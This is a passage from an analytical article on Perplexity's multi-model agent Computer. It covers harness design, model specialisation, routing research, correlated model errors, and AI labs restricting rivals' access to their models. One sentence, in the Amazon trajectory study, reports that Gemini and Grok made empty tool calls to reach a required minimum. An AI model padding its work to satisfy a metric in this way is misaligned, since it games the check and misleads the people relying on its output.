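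Perplexity will probably have to remove parts of Computer as often as it adds them. Instructions that make up for a model's poor planning become less useful as models get better at planning. Connectors, permissions and isolated workspaces should last longer, because even a far better model needs a way to reach a user's email and limits on what it can do there.

### Ease of use does not require many models

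Srinivas's best example of the third premise was OpenClaw. He told Goldman that terminals, API keys and permissions made it hard to set up. A user had to type commands, obtain the codes that let software use and pay for outside services, and decide which files and accounts the agent could reach. Srinivas compared this broad access to malware because it could so easily damage data or expose private information. He was talking about a competitor, but few people without technical training would want to do this setup, and an experienced user could still get the permissions wrong.

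Perplexity removed most of these steps by running Computer on its own servers. Pulse 2.0's *Perplexity Launches Computer, A Multi-Model AI System* paraphrases the company's description of it as a "universally accessible" harness that needs no local setup. But Perplexity could have done this with one model, because users of a hosted agent don't need a terminal or a spare Mac mini whether it runs on 19 models or only Claude. Several of the API keys that Perplexity manages for its users would also be unnecessary if they used only one supplier.

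OpenAI later launched an agent of this kind, ChatGPT Work, on 9 July 2026. It offers non-engineers the harness behind Codex. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI said ChatGPT Work and Codex had 10 million users combined, according to podcast notes on moon.fm. That total includes programmers who already used Codex, so it doesn't measure how many newcomers found the agent easy to use. Still, the launch shows that a frontier lab can package its own agent for a general audience and quickly reach a very large one.

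The other half of the premise concerns matching models to tasks. *Perplexity Wants to Replace Your Computer With 19 AIs* (Harvey, 2026) describes someone who starts a project in ChatGPT and then has to open one tool for an image, another for code and another for research. Handling all of these through one request saves effort, but one company may be able to supply all the capabilities that person needs. Google made the models for three of the six main jobs in Computer's launch line-up.

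Some users can also match models to tasks themselves. Srinivas's statistic that most of Perplexity's business users pick several models in a working day implies that they have preferences. They may choose badly, and most people would probably rather not choose at all. Even so, the third premise establishes only that people need a finished product. They have a reason to buy it from a company that combines rival labs' models only if those models differ enough for the combination to do better work.

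### Should the same company build the model and the harness?

Anthropic and OpenAI build both a model and a harness for it, and this may be the most serious difficulty for Srinivas's argument. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, studied the problem at Amazon by running 38 models in a harness called Simple Strands Agent. They found that model families needed different treatment:

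- GPT models preferred to change code through a particular command with its own format, and did worse without it.
- Grok 4.20 did poorly with one tool for both viewing and editing files, and better with separate tools. It also had trouble with line numbers, which helped most other models.
- Claude models thought for too long before acting. An instruction to make at least 50 tool calls helped. Gemini and Grok, given the same instruction, often made empty calls until they reached the number.

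The researchers attribute these preferences to training. Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, a shorter account of the work, concludes that effective agent design is "not entirely model agnostic" and recommends designing the model and harness together.

A frontier lab can both adjust the harness to suit the model and train the model on the tools and error messages that the harness uses. When Perplexity buys a finished model, it can only adjust the harness. Training can have a large effect. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on records of work in one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the untrained versions varied far less. OpenAI's reported advantage from running GPT-6 Astra in its own harness on a reasoning test also supports this.

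But Perplexity also has a good reply in the results from Simple Strands Agent. Gupta and colleagues used the same core harness for every model, with small adaptations for each model family, and compared their scores with those published by the model makers. Their harness matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 cases. They counted a match when the published figure fell within their margin of error, so small losses could have gone unnoticed. Amazon also has an interest in the result because it sells access to several companies' models. Still, if the labs had a large and general advantage, it should have shown up in more than five cases.

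Li and colleagues tested the labs' advantage more directly. Codex did not give GPT-6 Astra its highest score on any of the three benchmarks. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of them, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but lost to OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the labs because it sets each lab's one harness against whichever of four alternatives scored highest. The lab's own harness beat the average of the four in five of the six comparisons. It seems to be a safe choice, but one that a company can often improve on by testing several designs.

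*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found something similar on 36 long AI research tasks. GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2.7-Code both did slightly better on average in their makers' harnesses than in Claude Code. They got most of the same improvement in OpenCode, a vendor-neutral harness. The three models tested ranked in the same order in every harness, so the reversals in Li and colleagues' results do not happen everywhere.

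Another advantage of neutrality is that a company need not give work to its own models. OpenAI has an obvious reason to use GPT throughout its agent, even if Claude would do one part better. Perplexity's neutrality has limits, since it pays for every call and may prefer a cheaper model to a better one. It also has its own models to promote, including Sonar and the orchestrator it post-trained. But it can at least offer both Claude and GPT in the same task.

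Using this freedom well takes continual work, because Perplexity has to find out how each new model handles tools and errors. It has changed its default orchestrator often. A poor fit between model and harness can also be expensive. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in the DeepSeek Harness, where it also solved fewer tasks. A company that buys its models through an API would pay that difference itself or pass it on to customers.

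This tuning doesn't fit well with Srinivas's description of models as tools. A file system works much the same way for any program, but Claude and GPT can switch places in the rankings when the harness changes. The more closely Perplexity adapts Computer to a particular planner, the more work it will have to do to replace that planner.

The four premises also don't establish the conclusion. They could all be true, and coordination could be essential to users, even if many companies can supply it. Amazon has published the code for Simple Strands Agent, and mini-SWE-agent was competitive with Claude Code while using a single tool. If competitors can get a good harness for free, Perplexity will need to earn its money from parts of Computer that are harder to copy, such as the search index and the records of which passages were useful to its models.

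## Whether models are specialising and whether mixing them pays

Competitors can get a good harness for free, but this would matter less if Perplexity's mix of models did better work than any one lab's models could. That depends on how the models differ. The market could develop in three ways, each of which would give Perplexity a different reason to buy from several companies:

- Specialisation means that different models lead on different tasks. One might write the best code and another the best marketing copy. A company that matches models to tasks would then produce better work than a company that uses only one.
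- Commoditisation means that models become near substitutes. Choosing between them would not improve the work, but a buyer could save money by taking the cheapest.
- General improvement means that the newest model leads on most things until a newer one overtakes it. A buyer would need to switch often but would have little reason to use several models at once.

Leading models can converge, specialise and improve at the same time. They might be interchangeable for summarising an email but differ at debugging a large program, while each new release does both better than the last. Computer will always need some specialised models, because a model that writes text can't replace one that makes video. The disagreement is about the language models that plan, research, write and code.

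### What Perplexity's usage figures show

Perplexity's executives presented their evidence at the February briefing that VentureBeat attended. They said two models handled more than 90% of business customers' tasks on Perplexity in January 2025, but by December no model handled more than 25%. They also said a new frontier model had appeared every 17.5 days on average in 2025 (about 21 in the year), and that each had distinct strengths.

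One executive said models "are not commoditizing. They're specializing", and called Claude Opus 4.6 "a terrible writer" despite its skill at coding. The executives said a marketing team will generally do better with Gemini and an engineering team with Claude.

Usage shares are weak evidence that models are specialising. The executives acknowledged that Perplexity's routing had caused part of the shift. If its software sends research to Gemini and code to Claude, usage will look specialised whether or not each model is the best at that task. The figures don't separate Perplexity's routing from customers' choices.

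Offering more models also spreads usage, even if no model gets better at anything. If customers picked models at random, each model's share of tasks would fall from 50% with two models to 12.5% with eight. An even spread is what one would expect if the models were interchangeable.

The figures are also for individual models rather than the companies that make them. The claim that no model exceeded 25% would still hold if three versions of Claude had 20% each, which would give Anthropic 60% of the total. Frequent releases are at least as consistent with general improvement as with specialisation, since many customers will try whatever is new.

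Some evidence from outside Perplexity suggests that companies want more than one supplier. eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81% of chief information officers use three or more families of models in testing or production, up from 68% a year earlier. But that figure would include a company that tests three families and then buys one. Spending was much more concentrated, with 56% going to OpenAI.

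To show that models are specialising, Perplexity would need to give the same tasks to several models and compare the quality of the results. Benchmarks do this, although usually with shorter tasks than those Computer handles.

### Do the same models lead on everything?

Models that score well in one category, such as coding, tend to score well in others, such as maths, which suggests that they are not highly specialised. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

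Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and the newer of those two will win on almost any test. Perplexity chooses among models released within a few months of one another, and Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may disagree more about those. So the correlations are good evidence of general improvement, but they don't rule out specialisation among current models.

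Researchers have also looked for a few underlying abilities that could explain the scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used different benchmarks, and its main factor accounted for about half.

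The article's "Claudiness" is a second, weaker factor. Models that scored high on it did well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poorly at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 had the lowest score. The factor was only borderline significant, but it matches Perplexity's decision to use Claude for planning and code. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which draws on nearly the same data, also finds that one capability score predicts most results well, except for some models that are unusually good or bad in one area.

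The Epoch AI article considers two explanations for models improving on so many tests at once. One deep ability may be behind all the gains, or labs may be paying to improve many separate abilities at the same time. The article treats Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at maths as a by-product. If that is right, models can specialise, but a rich lab can also pay to remove a weakness, so a difference that Perplexity relies on this year may be gone in the next release.

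A more recent comparison comes from Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, who tested 14 models that were on sale in August 2026. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and three Chinese developers. Each model answered 294 questions in English, Korean and Hindi, divided equally among seven types of task:

- general knowledge
- maths
- following instructions
- extracting data from documents
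- calling software tools
- recognising when no available tool is suitable
- coding

Lee ran the test twice and counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times. Claude Opus 5 came first with 245 correct answers, one more than the runner-up, and the top seven models were within nine questions of each other. These differences are too small to mean much, since 5.4% of all results changed when Lee repeated the test.

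Even the winner depended on how Lee scored the answers. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus each came first under other reasonable scoring rules. Alibaba's Qwen model had a list price of $1.28 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 5. For a customer whose work resembled this mix of questions, the leading models were nearly interchangeable.

But they had different strengths, and giving each type of task to the model that did best on it would have raised the score from 245 to 266. A product could use this specialisation, because software can usually tell a coding request from a maths problem. The true gain is probably smaller, since Lee picked the winners and measured the improvement on the same questions. With only 42 questions of each type, some of the winners were probably lucky.

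Lee's results can't show which model is best for Computer's longer jobs. They also predate GPT-6 Astra, and Li, Zhou and colleagues showed that whether Astra beats Claude Opus 5 can depend on the harness. The claim that Claude writes badly is even harder to check, because a program can't mark marketing copy the way it can mark answers to Lee's questions.

### How often models fail together

The benefit of mixing models depends on which tasks each model fails as well as how many. If two models have the same score, using both helps only if each can do some tasks that the other fails.

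*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

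Models from the same company made more similar errors. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies, which weakens the case for combining the best models on the market.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern among newer models asked to judge which of two answers was better. The errors of frontier models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. On this task, then, using models from several frontier labs gave no more variety than using several models from Google. The errors of frontier and open-weight models were much less correlated, at 0.07, but the open-weight models were also less accurate.

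Models' errors overlapped even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o is an old model, but the results from Kim and colleagues give no reason to expect newer, more accurate models to differ more.

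A second model can still be useful, because even with a correlation of 0.42, one model gets many questions right that another gets wrong. The value of mixing models depends on how many such questions there are and whether software can tell which model to trust.

### How much a perfect router could gain

Suppose that model A solves 80 out of 100 tasks and model B solves 75. A perfect router would always choose a model that can solve the task, if either can. How far it improves on A alone depends on how much the models' failures overlap:

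| Out of 100 tasks | Both fail on the same 15 | Failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both models succeed | 70 | 60 |
| Only A succeeds | 10 | 20 |
| Only B succeeds | 5 | 15 |
| Both models fail | 15 | 5 |
| **Perfect router's score** | **85** | **95** |

If the failures are independent, B also fails on a quarter of the 20 tasks that A fails, or five, and solves the other 15. If the failures overlap on 15 tasks, B solves only five of those 20.

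A real router will also make mistakes. In the case with more overlap, the models give different results on 15 tasks, and A solves ten of them. The router therefore has to choose correctly on more than ten of the 15, or more than two-thirds, to beat A alone. If it sends six of these tasks to B and B solves only three, it gains those three but loses three that A would have solved, so its score is the same as A's.

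If the models fail independently, 35 tasks are contested and A wins 20 of them, so the router must be right on more than 57% of the contested tasks to beat always using A. More variety between models raises the possible gain and makes some of it easier to get.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) extends this reasoning to any number of models. The largest possible gain is the share of tasks that the best model fails, minus the share that every model fails. In the example above, that is 20 minus 15, or five points. The same limit applies to a majority vote, because neither a vote nor a router can produce a correct answer that none of the models gave.

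Chen also proves that, with three or more models, pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate this limit. Two groups of models can have identical pairwise correlations even though only one group contains a model that can succeed when the others fail. Perplexity would therefore have to test its models on the same tasks and count how often they all fail.

Chen did this with up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

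| Test | Models | Best single model | Perfect router | All models fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH-500) | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Science, multiple choice (GPQA Diamond) | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

A perfect router would therefore add about 10 to 15 percentage points. On an easier mix of questions, where Opus 4.8 already scored 92.3%, it would add 4.4 points.

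The perfect score in science is misleading because when 52 models answer a multiple-choice question, some may pick the right option by luck. Chen gave the models 79 of the same questions without the options, and for ten of them no model gave the right answer. Computer's users ask for reports and working programs, so the open-ended tests are a better guide to what it could gain from mixing models.

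Luck can also inflate the perfect router's score in open-ended tests, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and the router gets credit for choosing whichever model happened to succeed. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) examined five versions of a small image-and-text model that differed only in the randomness of their training. There was little reason to expect them to specialise, yet a perfect router appeared to do much better than any one of them. Random variation could account for about 85% of that apparent advantage.

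Luck seems to matter less when the models are really different. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models answer each question ten times and used the majority result. About 93% of the gap between the best real router and a perfect one remained.

### How close real routers come

A real router has to choose a model before it sees any answers. Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and the best results were 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router. The top five methods were only 0.22 points apart on average, and a simple one that looks up similar past questions did about as well as anything more elaborate.

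The routers had mostly learned which models were good overall. This works on easy questions, where almost any model succeeds. On hard questions, the few models that succeed are often not the best ones overall, and the routers tended not to choose them. Hard questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for more than half of the gap. Lu and colleagues then gave eight of the routers more than ten times as much training data, along with other improvements, which raised their scores by an average of 1.24 points.

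Chen also struggled to beat the best single model by routing among 15 models on the easier mix of questions. A simple trained router scored 90.6% and the best single model scored 90.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. Two stronger designs did worse than the single model. In another test, GPT-5-mini read each question along with a description of every model's strengths, then chose a model to answer it. It sent every question to the model with the best overall score.

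That last test closely resembles an orchestrator choosing a model for a job, and the result is discouraging. But the questions were mostly maths and general knowledge, which vary less than Computer's tasks. GPT-5-mini never had to handle jobs as different as researching a topic and building a website.

The results from small models are no better. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) tested eight models that were tiny by current standards. A perfect router would have gained 9.7 to 30.7 points over the best single model, depending on the benchmark. The best real router captured 7.5% to 14.4% of that, or 1.4 to 2.6 points. After correcting for having picked the best of 11 options, the researchers could not confirm that it had gained anything.

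In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results with 13 larger models, including GPT-5. The best router improved on GPT-5's average accuracy by about 4%. Several others did not improve on it, and OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% worse. That router was choosing from its own list of models, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it shows that having many models available doesn't guarantee good results.

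In the same work, adding more models brought smaller and smaller benefits, and a few well-chosen models could beat a larger random selection. The number of models in Perplexity's launch announcement, 19, therefore matters much less than whether each model can do something the others can't.

Lee's results help explain why sophisticated routers achieve so little. A perfect router would have answered 274 questions, 29 more than Claude Opus 5. Assigning one model to each type of task recovered 21 of those 29, and also accounting for language recovered two more. That left only six for a router that studies each question individually. Task type may account for a smaller share of the gains on new questions, but in *LLMRouterBench*, too, the leading routers did about as well as a rule that assigns one model to each benchmark.

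This is fairly good news for Computer's quality. Perplexity's launch line-up, with Claude for code and Gemini for research, was close to such a table. It gives less support to the argument that orchestration is a valuable product, because a competitor could write a similar table from public benchmarks and update it when new models come out. Perplexity says no other AI company has as much data on how businesses use different models. That data could help it keep the table current, but it would also need to know which results were good.

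Computer's orchestrator has an advantage over the routers in these studies because it can read a subagent's results and give the task to a different model if they look wrong. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers might improve if they could see part of a model's attempt before making the final choice. Trying a second model adds cost, however, and the orchestrator must first detect the mistake. The shared errors among frontier models make detection less likely, since an orchestrator may accept a wrong answer for the same reason that the subagent gave it.

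### Votes, teams and handovers

Asking several models the same question avoids having to choose one in advance, but somebody still has to decide which answer to believe. A majority vote often does worse than the best single model. Chen tried all 455 combinations of three models from the group of 15. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the best of the three on a hard test and 2 points below on easier questions. Two weaker models could outvote a stronger one that had the right answer.

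*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares 15 models with a majority vote among them. The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while the vote got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which concentrated their votes on that option.

Mixing can help when the models are about equally good. Chen found that three answers from different models of similar ability beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points on the hard test. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2 points, which could have been chance. Lee found seven models with nearly the same score, so there should be plenty of suitable models to mix.

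Chen's comparison probably gives a rough idea of what Perplexity's Model Council can add, though Model Council uses a fourth model to write a merged answer instead of counting votes. The comparison also gave both sides three answers, so a customer choosing between Model Council and one ordinary answer would have to consider the cost of the extra models.

Computer mostly divides a task among models, so Chen's limit, which covers only systems that select one of the models' complete answers, doesn't apply. When Gemini researches a report and Claude builds the web page, the result could be better than either model would produce alone. Every's coding test, in which GPT-5.5 did best with a plan by Claude Opus 4.7, offers some direct support for dividing the work, but the benefit may not carry over to research or office work.

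Dividing a project also creates handovers, and none of these studies measures how much gets lost in them. The payroll report described earlier needed five subagents for research, another for the spreadsheet and another for the web page. If each of those seven handovers had a 2% chance of losing something important, about 13% of such reports would contain a fault of this kind. The 2% is only an illustration, but losses that small could cancel out the benefit of choosing better models.

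A single lab's agent also has handovers if it uses subagents, so only the additional loss from mixing models should count against Perplexity. That loss may be small when the subagents exchange ordinary text and spreadsheets, and larger when one model continues another's half-finished program. The best way to measure it would be to run the same projects twice in one harness, once with a mix of models and once with the same model in every role.

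### Savings are easier to find than better answers

Routing has a stronger record at cutting costs. Lee's final table of assignments used cheaper models wherever a more expensive one had no consistent advantage. The assigned models answered 262 questions for $3.33, while Claude Opus 5 answered 245 for $7.69. The table's cost varied by about 15% between the two runs, so the 57% saving is unlikely to be a fluke.

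One of the 21 combinations of task type and language accounted for 88% of the remaining bill, and the other 20 together cost about 40 cents. A customer who used an expensive model for everything would pay a lot for questions that cheap models could answer just as well.

*LLMRouterBench* reports smaller savings. Its best router matched GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Again, this required a good router, and some of the methods Li and colleagues tested could not reach GPT-5's accuracy at any price.

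Apparent specialisation is sometimes just an opportunity to save money. *VidRouteBench* (2026) found clear, predictable differences in which video generator suited which prompt. But its options included cheap and expensive settings, and the researchers think the router mainly learned which prompts would turn out well on a cheap setting. The same method found almost no predictable specialisation among twelve closed models on RewardBench, a test with only one setting per model.

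These savings don't require models to specialise. They are just as available in a commodity market, where a buyer can take the cheapest model that is good enough. They don't always require several suppliers either. In August, OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in three versions, at list prices from $1.20 to $30 per million output tokens, so it could send easy work to the cheapest version without using another company's models. Perplexity's advantage is that it can also consider a cheap model from Google or Alibaba, which may be better value.

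Chen estimates that the price of a given level of capability fell about 14-fold between 2024 and 2026. A company that can quickly adopt new models will benefit from this even if it uses only one at a time. General improvement is therefore a good reason to be model-agnostic, but a much weaker reason to run many models in the same task.

Wanting models to be both specialised and easy to replace creates some tension. If Claude is much better than GPT at an important job, Perplexity gains more by using both, but losing Claude would also do more damage. Srinivas told Goldman that the model layer was "the most competitive it's ever been" and that Perplexity would adapt if a supplier changed its access. In Lee's tests, replacing Opus 5 with the runner-up would have meant one fewer correct answer out of 294, while matching models to types of task would have produced as many as 21 more.

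## Buying models from companies that sell rival agents

Perplexity pays Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for models, and all three sell agents to the same people it wants as customers. A consultant who needs a market report can ask Perplexity's Computer, which might use Claude for part of the work, or Claude Cowork, Anthropic's own agent for office tasks. Anthropic earns money either way if Computer uses Claude, but the amounts differ, and it deals directly with the consultant only through Cowork.

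A supplier in this position can hurt a buyer in four ways:

- It can refuse to sell, or sell so little that the buyer can't serve its customers.
- It can raise its prices, or charge the buyer more than people pay to use the same model in the supplier's own agent.
- It can keep its best model for itself or for chosen customers.
- It can copy the buyer's product.

A supplier that refuses to sell, charges more or withholds a model does serious damage only if the buyer has no good substitute. Having many suppliers doesn't prevent the damage one of them can do by copying the buyer.

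When Computer launched, VentureBeat raised the possibility that model suppliers could restrict Perplexity's access or degrade its service. Srinivas told Goldman that this didn't worry him. He said that Anthropic and Google had sent congratulations and that model makers benefit when their systems are part of broader workflows. He added that if a supplier changed its terms, competition among the labs would let Perplexity adapt.

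The congratulations are weak evidence because they were easy to send and arrived within a day of the launch, before anyone knew how many customers Computer would attract. The other two replies are claims about how labs behave, which can be checked against several disputes from 2025 and 2026.

### Windsurf and Cursor

Windsurf made a coding tool that offered models from several labs. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would lose nearly all its direct supply of Claude 3.x models, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf wrote the statement before Cognition bought it. Other companies that host the models could supply some Claude capacity, but not enough. Windsurf stopped offering Claude 3.x to free users unless they supplied their own API keys, and temporarily cut the price of Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage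 its use.

Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude days after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the planned purchase was the main reason. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also cited a shortage of computing power.

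Windsurf had already gone without direct access to the Claude 4 models on launch day. The American Bazaar noted that other coding tools, including Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have it. Those products also competed with Anthropic's Claude Code, so Anthropic was probably objecting to Windsurf's expected owner rather than to its product.

Later events fit that explanation. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition (the maker of Devin) bought Windsurf instead, and by 16 July all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The disruption lasted about six weeks.

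Windsurf had defended itself much as Srinivas later defended Computer. "The magic is in the product," it wrote, pointing to its interface, its understanding of a customer's existing work and its connections to other software. But The Decoder reported the view that these features don't matter if the code is poor, and that code quality depends on the model. Windsurf's features gave customers a reason to stay while the company looked for more capacity, but they didn't make up for losing Claude.

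Cursor, a larger coding tool, got a longer warning. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX, which had just bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion, that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff date 76 days later, on 12 November, and described this as the maximum notice in the contract. OpenAI also withheld its next model, Astra.

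OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition because it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service, given its experience with Elon Musk's companies. It alleged that Twitter had breached its contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath to a violation by xAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after "a change of control" (Shah and Kalia, 2026, Reuters).

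Cursor's users could still connect to supported OpenAI models with their own API keys, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). That workaround is tolerable for programmers but would work poorly for Perplexity, because much of Computer's appeal is that customers don't have to obtain keys or pay separate bills.

Cursor could also fall back on Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division and had offered on every plan since July. Constantin argues that this weakened OpenAI's leverage. Perplexity has no parent company with a frontier model. European law wouldn't help it much either, because the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider but not customers whom a provider drops.

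Each lab cut a customer's access after a competitor had bought that customer or was about to. Until then, Anthropic had sold models to Windsurf and OpenAI had sold them to Cursor, even though each lab had its own coding agent. So Perplexity is probably safer than Windsurf or Cursor was, as long as it remains independent.

The precedents make Perplexity harder to sell. An offer from Google could put Perplexity's supply of Claude and GPT at risk, and Windsurf lost most of its Claude capacity because of news reports alone about a possible sale. A bidder would have to account for this risk in its price.

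IDC is more pessimistic about the Cursor case. It sees the case as a sign that companies now use model access to compete, and argues that the withdrawal strengthens OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's stated grievance and its commercial interest both gave it reason to cut Cursor off, so it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered more. If the commercial interest mattered more, Perplexity's independence protects it less than the two precedents suggest.

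As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of a lab singling out Perplexity for restrictions. OpenAI published its customer story about Perplexity's use of Astra on 14 September, 17 days after telling Cursor it wouldn't get the model. The story is marketing, so its friendly tone means little, but a company is unlikely to advertise a customer it is preparing to drop.

### Flat prices for a lab's own agent, metered prices for others

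Labs sell the same models in two ways. People who use a lab's own apps usually pay a flat monthly subscription, while companies that use the API pay for every token. Some makers of outside harnesses avoided API prices by letting users log in with their Claude subscriptions. According to VentureBeat, OpenCode did this by imitating Anthropic's own command-line program.

Anthropic blocked this in January 2026. Over the next four months, it and Google changed the rules several times:

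- **January:** Anthropic said unauthorised harnesses caused technical problems and directed their makers to the API.
- **February:** Google restricted the accounts of some subscribers who had used Gemini through OpenClaw. Anthropic then rewrote its consumer terms to rule out logins from outside tools. Both events are in *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a timeline on a personal blog.
- **April:** Anthropic told subscribers that their plans would no longer cover OpenClaw or, soon, any other outside harness. They would still cover Claude Code and Cowork, according to the email reproduced in *Tell HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News. The Decoder (2026) reported a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.
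- **May:** Anthropic allowed outside tools on paid plans again, but with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

The difference between the two prices can be large. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* describes its analyst's own use of OpenClaw on a Claude Max subscription. After the April change, the same work would have cost $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 over a 30-day month. The analyst admits to being a demanding user, and most people would pay much less.

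These rules didn't affect Computer directly, because Perplexity buys its models through the API, but they show the disadvantage it faces. A Cowork user pays a flat subscription, while Perplexity pays for each token its customers use and has to recover the cost. Economists call it a margin squeeze when a supplier leaves a competitor too little room between the price of an input and the price of the finished product. The size of any squeeze here is unknown, because Perplexity may have negotiated discounts and a lab's subscriptions have usage limits.

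Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, who by then worked for OpenAI, thought Anthropic's motive was competitive. TechDefused reported that he accused the company of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then locking out the open-source alternative.

A shortage of computing power is at least as good an explanation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth but had seen "something more like 80x", according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Axios points out that a person might send hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. A flat price that covers a person's prompts can therefore lose a lot of money when the customer runs agents.

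The shortage is still bad news for Perplexity. Anthropic's April email cited limited capacity and the need to put its core products first, according to Forrester. So even a lab with no wish to harm its competitors may serve its own agent first when it is short of capacity. Srinivas's claim that labs gain from being part of other companies' workflows is true mainly when the labs have capacity to spare.

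These disputes gave more support to his reply about competition. Soon after the January block, OpenCode released a version that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions and that OpenAI had helped build, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). When Anthropic introduced the separate credit in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two months of free Codex.

OpenAI's two responses would affect Perplexity differently. In January, OpenAI helped an outside harness replace Claude, which is what Srinivas expects to happen if a supplier turns hostile. In May, it invited the customers to switch to its own agent. If labs compete by giving away their agents, Perplexity may be able to replace models more easily but have a harder time selling its own product.

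### Who gets the newest model

A lab can also keep selling to a competitor but hold back its latest model, as Anthropic did with Windsurf and Claude 4. This could hurt Perplexity more than most buyers, because Perplexity promises customers the best model for each job. At the rate new frontier models appeared in 2025, a company that got each one two months late would always be about three releases behind.

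There is no sign that this has happened to Perplexity. It made a new OpenAI model its default planner in May and brought back Claude Fable 5 on the day Anthropic restored access.

The US government's June order against Fable 5 applied even to foreign nationals working at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026).

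Buying from several labs gave Perplexity an advantage during the shutdown. Anthropic had to fall back on its older models, while Perplexity could also offer the latest ones from OpenAI and Google. A customer worried about government orders or long outages would have good reason to prefer Computer to an agent that depends on one lab.

### Copying in both directions

Perplexity has often been early with an idea, then lost its lead. *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* (Asplund, 2026) lists search with citations in 2022, shopping and advertising in 2024, and the Comet browser in 2025. In Asplund's account, the AI labs typically eroded these advantages within 6 to 12 months. Perplexity is betting that agents will be different, because the data it gathers on customers' workflows may be harder to copy than a feature.

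But rivals offered agents that carry out whole tasks before Perplexity did. OpenAI launched one in July 2025, seven months before Computer. It worked on its own virtual computer, and the examples in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) included "analyze three competitors and create a slide deck", which is close to the payroll firm's request. Cowork was also on sale before Computer. VentureBeat quoted a description of Computer as "somewhere between OpenClaw and Claude Cowork".

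Computer stood out because it combined models from competing labs, the feature those labs are least likely to copy. They may not need to, because a customer who wants a good report will probably not care how many companies' models went into it.

### The rival agents in December 2026

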